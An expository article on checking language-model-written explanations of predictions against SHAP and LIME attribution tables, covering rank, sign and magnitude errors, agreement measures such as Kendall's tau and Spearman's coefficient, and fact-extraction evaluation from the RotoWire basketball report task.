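# Checking a written explanation against a feature-attribution table: rank, sign and magnitude

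## What a feature-attribution table says and what a written explanation does with it

A feature-attribution table explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It lists the model's inputs, called features, and gives each one a signed number, the attribution, which shows how far that feature moved the prediction up or down. Researchers have recently begun giving these tables to large language models and asking for an explanation in prose. Most people find prose easier to read than a column of decimals, but the explanation can be wrong. The language model may put the features in the wrong order, say that a feature counted in an applicant's favour when it counted against them, or make a minor feature sound decisive. Whether a sentence is an error depends on what the numbers mean, and they are easy to misread.

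### How SHAP and LIME produce the numbers

The most popular source of these tables is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features, and the payoff is the gap between the model's prediction for this case and a baseline, usually its average prediction. To find the share of feature *j*, SHAP takes some set *S* of the other features, compares the model's expected output when it knows *S* alone with its output when it knows *S* and *j*, and averages that difference over every possible *S*:

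$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_{S \cup \{j\}} - f_S\big]$$

*F* is the full set of features, and *f* with a subscript is the expected output given only the features in the subscript. The fraction is a weight equal to the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*.

The lecture slides of Interpretable Machine Learning, from LMU Munich, contain a case small enough to do by hand. A model predicts bike rentals from humidity, temperature and wind speed. Its average prediction is 4,515, and its prediction for one particular observation is 2,573. The attribution of humidity comes from four comparisons:

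| Features already known | Output without humidity | Output with humidity | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4,515 | 4,635 | +120 | 2/6 |
| temperature | 3,087 | 3,060 | −27 | 1/6 |
| wind speed | 4,359 | 4,450 | +91 | 1/6 |
| temperature and wind speed | 2,623 | 2,573 | −50 | 2/6 |

The weighted average for humidity is +34, which doesn't show that humidity raises the prediction in two of the rows and lowers it in the other two. The same procedure gives −1,654 for temperature and −322 for wind speed. The three attributions add up to −1,942, which is exactly the prediction (2,573) minus the baseline (4,515). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it is why one can read a SHAP table as a full account of the difference between the two.

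Whoever computes the attributions must still decide what "not knowing" a feature means. One option is to fill in the unknown feature with values drawn from a reference set of cases. Another is to average only over cases that resemble this one in the known features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two options agree only when the features are statistically independent, and that an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices.

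The main alternative is LIME, introduced in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most influence to the copies nearest the original. The fitted weights serve as the attributions. They need not add up to the gap between prediction and baseline, and the two methods can disagree about the same case.

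### Rank, sign and magnitude

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a bank will refuse a loan, and this is the attribution table for one applicant. A positive attribution raises the estimated probability of refusal.

| Feature | Feature value | Attribution | Rank | Pushes towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 48 months | +0.135 | 1 | refusal |
| Account balance | 150 | −0.060 | 2 | approval |
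| Previous loans | 3 | −0.058 | 3 | approval |
| Years in job | 2 | +0.010 | 4 | refusal |

If the model had no other inputs, its estimate for this applicant would lie 0.027 above the baseline, the sum of the four attributions.

The feature value describes the applicant, while the attribution measures how that value affected the model's prediction. With a different model, the 48 months would stay the same, but the +0.135 could change to any value. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, note that feature values are not strictly part of SHAP. They check them anyway, because the language model that writes the explanation receives both columns and can misstate either.

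Rank is a feature's place when the features are ordered by the absolute size of their attributions. Sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the model's output. Magnitude is the absolute size itself, which shows how far apart two features are, while rank shows only their order. In this table, loan length has more than twice the magnitude of any other feature, while account balance and previous loans differ by only 0.002. A writer who put loan length "just ahead of" account balance would rank the two correctly but greatly understate the difference in their magnitudes.

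The sign of an attribution depends on which outcome the table explains. When there are only two outcomes, their probabilities add up to one, so a push of 0.135 towards refusal is also a push of 0.135 away from approval. The table for "approve" is therefore the table for "refuse" with every sign reversed and the ranks and magnitudes unchanged. Published examples follow both conventions, even from the same research group. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) has a credit example in which a negative number counts against the applicant, while *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) uses one in which a positive number does.

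There is a subtler trap. A positive attribution does not mean that more of the feature would raise the outcome. The simplest case shows why. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the attribution as the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average:

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \text{average of } x_j)$$

Suppose each extra year in a job lowers the estimated risk of refusal by 0.005, and the average applicant has been in their job for four years. An applicant with two years then gets an attribution of −0.005 × (2 − 4) = +0.010, the figure in the loan table. The sign is positive because two years is below this group's average, even though one more year would lower the risk.

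Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, derive the same reversal and show that it matters in practice. Of the 150 business papers they found that used SHAP or LIME, 42% drew conclusions about the underlying data from the attributions, such as "this factor has a positive effect on that outcome". On simulated data with a known linear rule and more than 20 features, the SHAP signs generally matched the true direction of effect less than half the time.

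Even subtracting the average does not help when the model is not linear. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied SHAP and other methods whose attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline and which treat each feature on its own when the features do not interact. They proved that, for reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, a person who uses these attributions to infer how the output would respond to a change in a feature cannot be sure of doing better than guessing without further assumptions. Even a zero attribution does not guarantee that the model is insensitive to the feature. So the loan table supports only the sentence "the length of this loan pushed the estimate towards refusal", and not "a shorter loan would have improved your chances".

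### Why people want prose, and what kind

A written version is appealing because there are so many ways to misread a table. Martens and colleagues argue that SHAP output suits model builders better than the people affected by the decisions, partly because SHAP assigns a number to every feature and there may be dozens or hundreds. They cite communication research in which non-experts take in narratives faster than logical-scientific descriptions. They also cite European data-protection law, which requires "clear and plain language".

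They then had GPT-4 write short stories from SHAP tables and tested 68 people on credit decisions, using the stories for some questions and SHAP plots for others. When asked to pick the best one-sentence summary of why an applicant got their rating, 83.8% chose correctly from the story and 33.8% from the plot. The story's advantage was smaller on the other questions. When asked how a change in two features would affect the decision, 64.7% answered correctly with the story and 48.5% with the plot, although Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions cannot support this kind of inference in general. When people had to pick the statement that matched the explanation, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

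Cedro and Martens distinguish a description, which restates the scores one after another, from a narrative, which connects them into an account of why the prediction came out as it did. A narrative, in their terms, has continuous structure, cause and effect, fluent language and varied vocabulary. In their example, the model rates an applicant a good credit risk, and the description reports that the most important feature is the credit amount, "with a SHAP contribution of +0.13". The figures are correct, but a reader would naturally assume that the +0.13 counted towards the good rating, when positive values in this table count towards bad risk. In the narrative version, the credit amount pushes the assessment towards bad risk and the applicant's age, 22, pulls it back.

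*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual way to produce a written explanation, which is to compute the SHAP values, sort them by absolute size, keep the top few, and put them in a prompt for a language model with some background information. The language model turns most of the numbers into words. A rank becomes "the main reason", a sign becomes "counts against", and a magnitude becomes "slightly". The narrative may also add reasons, such as that a long loan leaves more time for things to go wrong. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call these additions assumptions and separate them from faithfulness, since the table could not confirm or refute them.

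### Reading the loan narrative back into a table

Here is a narrative that a language model might write from the loan table:

> The 48-month loan term counts most against this applicant. Their 3 previous loans count in their favour, and their account balance of 510 does too, but less. Their time in their current job also helps slightly.

It reads well, and nothing in it would strike a loan officer as odd. To check it, a careful reader ignores the original table for a moment and writes down only what the text commits the writer to:

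| Feature | Rank | Sign (positive = towards refusal) | Feature value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 1 | + | 48 |
| Previous loans | 2 | − | 3 |
| Account balance | 3 | − | 510 |
| Years in job | 4 | − | null |

"Null" means the narrative gives no figure. Leaving a number out is different from getting it wrong, and a writer who wants readable prose will leave out several.

Compared with the original, the extracted table swaps the places of previous loans and account balance, and it gives the balance as 510 instead of 150. The job pushed slightly towards refusal but appears in the narrative as helping the applicant. That last mistake is easy to make, because steady work generally helps a borrower, and two years in a job counts against this applicant only in comparison with other applicants.

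Some of these errors are more serious than others. The swapped ranks misreport a difference of 0.002, which hardly anyone would act on, but the wrong balance could lead the applicant to dispute a figure the bank never used. The extracted table has no magnitude column because the narrative gives no attribution sizes, only phrases like "most heavily" and "slightly". "Slightly" is a fair description of 0.010, though the writer got the direction wrong.

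### Three senses of being right

All the errors in the loan narrative are failures of faithfulness to the table. Anyone with both the narrative and the table can find them. Similar errors occur in published samples. In the credit story that Martens and colleagues published, the applicant lives in "their own house", but the feature table lists "rent".

Whether the table is faithful to the model is a separate matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a prediction. Faithfulness is much harder to check, because nobody can observe that process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results can differ between tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as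 an open problem. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues assume the SHAP table is correct and measure the narrative against it. A narrative could therefore match the table on every rank, sign and value and still misdescribe the model if the table is unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg use plausibility in another sense, to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. They warn that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and that this may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the unfaithful explanation that comes with it. They also argue that human ratings of an explanation's quality measure plausibility, regardless of what the raters are asked.

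In surveys by Martens and colleagues, lay readers found the GPT-4 stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. Those readers saw the applicants' or students' features and the story, but no SHAP values, so they could not have noticed a wrong rank or a reversed sign. Data scientists, who did see the SHAP values, were convinced in 77.8% of cases. The two groups differ in more than what they saw, so the gap is only weak evidence that seeing the values explains the difference. Five of the data scientists did, however, object that the stories made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct.

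Asking people directly about accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues showed 20 raters two answers to each of 20 questions about credit and diabetes predictions, one from a fixed template and one from a language model, together with the data behind them. Experts judged the language model's answers less factually correct than the templates, while lay raters judged them more correct. Agreement within each group was also low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the three most consistent experts reached 0.018 on factual correctness and the three most consistent lay raters 0.036. For answers drawn from SHAP values, the figures were 0.295 and 0.131, which is higher but still low, even though the raters had written guidelines and worked examples.

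## Measures for comparing two attribution tables

If raters can't agree on whether an explanation is correct, the alternative is to count its errors. This requires rules for how heavily to penalize a swapped pair of features and whether an omitted feature is a mistake. The rules for narratives grew out of research on a different problem, in which two explanation methods produce different tables for the same prediction. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues say their rank and sign scores were inspired by *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), which was published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2024.

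### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues began by interviewing 25 data scientists at three American companies who all used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two of the 25 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

When asked what they would call a conflict, 21 respondents mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned a feature with effects in opposite directions, and 18 mentioned a different order among the top features. Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features they cared about, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan decision.

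Hardly any respondents compared the attribution values themselves. All but one said that numbers from different methods are not comparable, since LIME and SHAP calculate them differently. The measures that Krishna and colleagues built from these answers therefore ignore magnitude, which makes sense for comparing LIME with SHAP. The rank and sign scores for narratives ignore magnitude too, which makes less sense because a narrative describes the numbers in the table beside it.

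### The six measures

Four of the measures look only at the *k* highest-ranked features in each table. Write *T*(*A*) for the set of top *k* features in table *A*, *r* for a feature's rank and *s* for its sign. Then:

$$\text{Feature agreement} = \frac{|T(A) \cap T(B)|}{k}$$

$$\text{Rank agreement} = \frac{|\{f \in T(A) \cap T(B) : r_A(f) = r_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{Sign agreement} = \frac{|\{f \in T(A) \cap T(B) : s_A(f) = s_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

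$$\text{Signed rank agreement} = \frac{|\{f \in T(A) \cap T(B) : r_A(f) = r_B(f),\ s_A(f) = s_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that both tables have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both tables, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has the same position and sign.

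The loan narrative can stand in for a second explanation method. Table *A* is the original attribution table, and table *B* is the one that a careful reader extracted from the text, with previous loans and account balance swapped and the sign of years in job reversed. The scores depend heavily on *k*:

| *k* | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Signed rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
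| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the row for *k* = 2, sign agreement is only 0.50, although the signs of both top features are correct in the narrative. This is because account balance is second in the original table but third in the extracted one, so it drops out of the overlap, and the formula still divides by 2. All four measures divide by *k*, so a feature missing from the overlap counts as a disagreement on rank and sign as well as on membership.

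If the narrative had left out the sentence about the applicant's job, sign agreement with *k* = 4 would stay at 0.75, because the measure counts an absent sign the same as a wrong one. The accuracy scores for narratives divide by the number of signs stated in the text, so the same omission would raise sign accuracy from 0.75 to 1.

The remaining two measures take a set *F* of *n* features that the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all possible pairs that both tables put in the same order:

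$$\text{Pairwise rank agreement} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four features make six pairs. The narrative reverses one of them, previous loans and account balance, and scores 5/6. For rank correlation, Krishna and colleagues use Spearman's coefficient, which takes the difference *d* between a feature's two ranks, squares it and adds up the squares:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

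Two features in the narrative are each one place off, so the sum is 2 and the coefficient is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

Kendall's tau is not among the six, but Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest it as a possible refinement of their rank score. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without ties, it is pairwise rank agreement rescaled to run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.

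One narrative has now scored 0.50, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.83 for the order of its features, and all four figures are correct.

### What the comparisons of explanation methods found

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explanation methods, four datasets and several kinds of model. One dataset, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the model predicts whether a commercial algorithm rates them a high risk of reoffending. For a neural network on this data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning the two methods ranked the features in nearer to opposite orders than the same order. Agreement on rank also fell as *k* grew.

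On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement between the methods on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole regions of a picture, while two other methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of these differences come from the measures. On COMPAS, which has seven features, Krishna and colleagues set *k* at 5 and found somewhat higher values for feature agreement than for most of the other measures. But any two lists of five features drawn from seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.60, and two random lists would average 0.71. Rank agreement would average only 0.14 for two random orders of the seven features, and 0.05 for two random orders of the 20 features in German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. Krishna and colleagues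 found lower rank agreement on German Credit than on COMPAS, and they suggest the larger number of features as one possible reason.

A second group of 25 participants, 12 of them from the first, then looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They picked the SHAP explanation in 66.7% of the conflicts that included one, often because SHAP was the usual choice for tabular data. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two used some other measure of quality.

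Sarpong and Commey object that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because methods that compute different quantities need not agree. In their view, a conflict between two methods is meaningful only if both use the same baseline and the same way of removing features. The COMPAS results fit this objection fairly well. Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients around the input. Both agreed much less with methods that also account for the size of the input.

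The writer of a narrative, by contrast, had one table to report, so if the extracted table differs from it, either the writer or the extractor made a mistake. The measures therefore suit narratives better than they suit the purpose Krishna and colleagues designed them for, at least where a mismatch in rank matters.

### Swaps and near-ties

When two lists rank the same features, a feature in the wrong position always displaces another. Rank agreement counts both as errors, so the one ordering mistake in the loan narrative halves its score. For the same reason, a score of 0.75 is impossible with four features.

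The effect is easier to see with other orders of the same four features:

| Change to the correct order | Rank agreement | Pairwise rank agreement | Kendall's tau | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance and previous loans swapped | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Previous loans and years in job swapped | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Loan length and years in job swapped | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.67 | −0.80 |
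| Years in job moved from last to first | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |

Rank agreement gives the first three narratives the same score, even though the third swaps the most and least important features. The fourth narrative scores zero because moving one feature shifts the other three down a place without changing their order. Kendall's tau and Spearman's coefficient distinguish these cases much better.

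Krishna and colleagues also tried a less strict version of rank agreement, in which a shared feature scores 1 − *d*/*k*, where *d* is the distance between its two ranks. The loan narrative scores 0.875, which seems fairer for one small swap. But poor matches also score fairly high. A random order of four features averages 0.69, and a complete reversal scores 0.50.

Every measure in the table gives the first and second rows the same score. The first row swaps account balance (−0.060) and previous loans (−0.058), which are almost equal. The second swaps previous loans and years in job (+0.010), although previous loans has nearly six times the magnitude.

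*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives an extreme example in which two methods score the words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Both give "great" a high score (1.00 and 0.80) and the other six words scores between 0.01 and 0.06, but they rank those six in opposite orders. Kendall's tau, which uses only the ranks, is −0.43, so the methods appear to contradict each other. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99.

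Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation for this reason, and found that it also gave higher agreement than tau on real models. Higher agreement is not necessarily more accurate, though, and one dominant feature can push Pearson's correlation close to 1 regardless of the other features. Most narratives also give no attribution sizes to correlate. A scorer could instead use the magnitudes in the original table to penalize some rank errors more heavily than others, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues mention weights as an extension.

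Another reason to forgive near-ties is that the table itself may not be stable. SHAP usually estimates its averages from a random sample of cases, and a new sample gives slightly different attributions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP five times on the same model and the same cases, with 100 sampled background cases each time. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. Almost none of the changes looked large when measured by ordinary distance between the two lists of attributions. The likely explanation, according to Hwang and colleagues, is that many features have similar magnitudes, so a small change in the numbers can reorder them.

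The problem varies a lot between datasets. On German Credit, the same kind of network kept the same leading feature in about 96 to 97% of runs. Still, a rerun could close a gap of 0.002, so a narrative that ranks previous loans above account balance might contradict the current table but match one from a later run.

### Exact ties

Rounding can turn a near-tie into an exact tie. To two decimals, account balance and previous loans both have an attribution of −0.06. A language model given only the rounded table has no basis for ordering them, and a scorer that uses the unrounded figures will mark half of all guesses wrong.

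The scorer can break ties by some arbitrary rule. In the code of Hwang and colleagues, the sorting routine determines the order of tied features, and a different routine in the same analysis may order them differently. The pairwise measure of Krishna and colleagues also treats ties arbitrarily. For each pair, it records a 1 if the feature listed first is more important and a 0 otherwise, including when the two tie. If account balance is listed first and ties with previous loans, a narrative that ranks previous loans higher counts as agreeing with the table, and one that ranks account balance higher counts as disagreeing. Listing previous loans first would reverse these results.

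Another option is to give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy, here 2.5 each. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, also do this for near-ties, grouping scores that lie within one hundredth of the range between the highest and lowest scores. In the loan table the magnitudes run from 0.010 to 0.135, so the cutoff would be 0.00125, and account balance and previous loans, 0.002 apart, would stay separate. A cutoff twice as wide would merge them, so the choice of cutoff determines whether the narrative contains a ranking error.

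Levi-Yosefi and colleagues can give tied features their average rank because their measure adds up distances between ranks. Average ranks don't work when a measure scores exact positions. If two features tie for second and third place, both get rank 2.5, so a narrative that places one second and the other third loses both points, in either order.

Kendall's tau handles ties better. The version in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) counts a tied pair as neither agreeing nor disagreeing but keeps it in the denominator. If the two loan features tied, either order would score 5/6, or 0.83. The version in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) also adjusts the denominator for ties, which raises the score to 0.91. Both scores are below 1, so both versions slightly penalize a narrative for ordering features that are tied in the table.

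### What a guess would score

A rank agreement of 0.50 is hard to judge without knowing what a writer who ignored the table would score. If the narrative names all *n* features in random order, each has a 1 in *n* chance of being in the correct position, so the average score is 1/*n*. This average is 0.25 for the four features that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues give their language models, and 0.33 for the three in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*.

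Signs chosen by coin flip score 0.50 on average for any number of features, but a narrative that calls every attribution positive scores 0.75 if three of the four attributions in the table are positive. Signed rank agreement has a much lower chance level, 1/(2*n*) for *n* features, or about 0.13 for four, because a guess must get both the position and the sign right. For a random order, pairwise rank agreement averages 0.50, while Kendall's tau and Spearman's coefficient average zero.

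The number of features also changes what a given mistake costs:

| | Three features | Four features |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, average rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Chance that a random order is entirely correct | 1 in 6 | 1 in 24 |
| Reversed order, rank agreement | 0.33 | 0 |
| One swap of neighbours, rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| One swap of neighbours, Kendall's tau | 0.33 | 0.67 |
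| One swap of neighbours, Spearman | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With three features, reversing the order leaves the middle one in place, so a completely backwards narrative scores 0.33. A narrative with one small swap also scores 0.33, as does a random guess on average. With four features, the backwards narrative scores 0 and the one with a small swap scores 0.50.

Random order is also a very easy baseline to beat. The usual prompt lists the features from most to least important, so a language model that mentions them in that order gets every rank right without interpreting any of the numbers. Hwang and colleagues use a stricter baseline when they compare SHAP runs. They generate pairs of rankings by lightly scrambling one shared order, then check whether the real runs differ by more than those pairs do.

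Rank scores for different numbers of features therefore can't be compared directly. An average of 0.60 is further above chance with four features than with three. Rescaling the scores so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect order stays at 1 would turn 0.60 into 0.47 for four features and 0.40 for three. Even then, a narrative that swaps two neighbouring features would score 0.33 with four features and 0 with three.

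## Checking basketball reports against box scores

All of these measures compare two tables, but a narrative is text, so someone has to turn it into a table first. A careful reader can do this for one loan applicant but not for thousands. Researchers in data-to-text generation, who build programs that write prose from structured data, met this problem several years earlier with reports on basketball games.

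### The RotoWire task

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, paired about 4,900 professionally written game reports from RotoWire, which serves fantasy-basketball fans, with the games' box scores. A box score lists the statistics of both teams and their players. The task is to write the report from the box score. The average report has 337 words and the average box score has 628 entries, so the writer must leave most of the entries out.

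Each entry is a fact made up of an entity, a type and a value, such as (Russell Westbrook, points, 50). Wiseman and colleagues trained several neural networks on the reports. The networks wrote fluently but made many errors. In one generated report, the Houston Rockets "out-rebound the Rockets 49 - 49".

### Why word overlap misses a wrong number

At the time, researchers usually scored such texts with BLEU, a measure designed for machine translation. BLEU counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words in the generated text also occur in a human-written reference, and combines the four shares into one score. Suppose the human report has the sentence "Harden scored 25 points in the win":

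| Generated sentence | Matching words | Matching word pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden scored 15 points in the win | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.49 |
| The winners got 25 points from Harden | 4 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 0 |

The false sentence scores much higher than the true one, which scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole set of texts, which makes zeros rare, but a wrong number still lowers the score very little. So does a reversed sign, since "counts against" and "counts for" differ by one word.

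Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, argue that measures should not be used to test accuracy if they compare a report with a reference text by wording rather than meaning. The reference text may also be wrong. In 40 human-written RotoWire reports, their annotators found an average of 1.6 genuine errors per report, such as listing 43 minutes of playing time for a player who played 34.

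### Extracting the facts first

Wiseman and colleagues built a program that extracts facts from the text. It pairs each possible entity with each possible value in the same sentence and predicts which type of fact connects them, if any. For example, it should return (Marc Gasol, points, 18) for "Marc Gasol scored 18 points".

The extractor's training labels came from matching human reports to box scores, so no sentences had to be labelled by hand. If a sentence contains a player's name and a number, and the box score lists that number for that player, the matching entry is the label. If a player has five rebounds and five assists, a "5" could refer to either, so training accepts both labels. On held-out reports, the extractor was over 90% accurate and recovered about 60% of the facts that the box score supported.

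Let *G* be the facts extracted from the generated report, *H* those extracted from the human report on the same game, and *T* those in the box score. Wiseman and colleagues then compute three kinds of score:

$$\text{Precision of stated facts} = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|G|}$$

$$\text{Selection precision} = \frac{|G \cap H|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{selection recall} = \frac{|G \cap H|}{|H|}$$

$$\text{Order similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(G, H)}{\max(|G|, |H|)}$$

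Here *d* is the Damerau-Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and adjacent swaps needed to turn one sequence of facts into the other. Kendall's tau would not work because it compares two orderings of the same items, and two reports rarely mention the same facts.

The loan narrative gives three feature values (48, 3 and 510), and two are correct, so its precision is 0.67. Its feature order is one swap away from the reference order, which is the table's ranking, so its order similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

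The RotoWire results show how far these scores can diverge from BLEU. One system in the comparison filled fixed sentences with the statistics of the six highest scorers, without using a neural network.

| Report | Precision of stated facts | Facts extracted per report | Selection precision / recall | BLEU (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 92% | 12.8 | 100% / 100% | 100 |
| Fixed sentences | 99% | 49.7 | 18% / 66% | 6.9 |
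| Best neural network | 71% | 12.6 | 22% / 27% | 14.5 |

The fixed sentences are almost always correct, but their BLEU score is less than half that of a network that gets more than a quarter of its facts wrong. Only the selection scores show that the fixed sentences also contain far more facts than a human would choose.

Wiseman and colleagues checked the extractor by asking people to count the supported and contradicted facts in sample sentences. By those counts, the weakest network was 42% correct and the one with the highest extraction score was 67% correct, close to the extractor's figures of 48% and 69%. For the human-written reports, however, the raters' counts give 74%, while the extractor gave 92%. The extractor may be less reliable on freer prose.

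### Counting the errors by hand

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) gave the extractor a harder test. They paid three people to mark every error in 21 generated reports and kept the errors that a majority had marked. Annotators qualified by finding at least 70% of the known errors in a trial text. Eighteen people took the trial, of whom ten made no effort and four passed. Checking one report cost about $30.

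The annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per report, in texts averaging 289 words:

| Error type | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | a first half of 59–42 that was really 46–52 | 184 |
| Name | Monday instead of Wednesday | 105 |
| Word | "out-scored", of the team that was behind | 80 |
| Context | an opponent who "added 15 points", as if he were a team-mate | 19 |
| Not checkable | a player's average for the season so far | 6 |
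| Other | nonsense | 3 |
| No majority for any type | | 21 |

The annotators' agreement on the type of error was 0.79. On a similar scale, agreement among Feustel and colleagues' raters on overall factual correctness was barely above zero. The tasks differ a lot, but it is evidently easier to agree on whether a player scored 18 points than on how correct a whole text is.

Some errors have more than one valid description. If a report credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and six rebounds, an annotator can correct one name or two numbers. Thomson and Reiter asked annotators for the fewest corrections. The swapped features in the loan narrative can similarly count as two wrong positions or one reversed pair.

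An extended version of the 2017 extractor detected 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors in these annotations. It could not detect the other types, so it found roughly a quarter of all the errors. Developers had been reporting precision above 90% for their systems on the same score. In a larger sample, Thomson and colleagues counted 17 and 19 errors per report for two systems whose published precision was over 87%.

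The two results are compatible because precision covers only extracted facts, so it leaves out any error the extractor misses. The extractor missed many errors. Some involved facts that the box score doesn't list directly, such as a "double-double" (ten or more in exactly two of five statistics) or a half-time score (the box score gives only quarter scores). The extractor was also trained on facts that match the data, so it had no examples of invented ones.

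### The shared task of 2021

Thomson and Reiter then invited other researchers to find a cheaper way to detect the errors. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, gave the participants 60 annotated reports for training and tested their methods on 30 more, which contained 622 errors. Recall is the share of the annotated errors that a method found, and precision is the share of its reported errors that were real. The table gives recall first:

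| Error type | 2017 extractor (on the 21 earlier reports) | Charles University and Pompeu Fabra | National Institute of Japanese Literature | Laval University, with a human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.34 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.86 / 0.88 |
| Name | 0.39 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.36 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.94 |
| Word | none found | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
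| Context | none found | none found | none found | 0.75 / 0.40 |
| Not checkable | none found | none found | none found | 0.24 / 0.39 |
| All types | | 0.69 / 0.76 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.88 |

The best automatic method, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra, generated simple true sentences from the game data instead of extracting facts. It selected the ones most similar to the sentence being checked, and a language model trained on annotated and artificial errors compared them with that sentence and marked the wrong words. Because the method checked one sentence at a time, it could not detect that a player belonged to the other team.

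The entry from Eurecom, a French graduate school, was the closest to extraction and comparison. It identified claims, worked out which statistic each one referred to, and looked that statistic up. It found only 8% of all errors and 21% of number errors, its main target. This is a poor result, though the reason may be the quality of extractors in 2021 more than the approach itself.

All the automatic methods missed the same 84 errors. Only 27 were simple, such as one player's statistics under another's name. Another 26 were comparisons between two teams, and 14 involved phrases like "the only other" player to reach ten points, which one can check only by looking at every player on the team. This suggests that automatic methods are likely to miss errors in rank too, because every statement of rank compares rows.

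### From stated facts to implied ranks

The general procedure works well for attribution tables. Extracting facts before comparing them lets a checker trace a low score to a particular fact, such as the 510 in the loan narrative. Separating correctness from selection is just as useful. Thomson and colleagues point out that a 300-word text cannot report thousands of data points, so leaving one out is a question of selection, not an error.

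The order of the facts in a basketball report is a matter of style. When Wiseman and colleagues asked people to rate it, they found no significant differences between human and generated reports. Rank is part of the data in an attribution table, however, so an explanation that gets a rank wrong contains a factual error. Writers often convey rank only by the order in which they mention the features.

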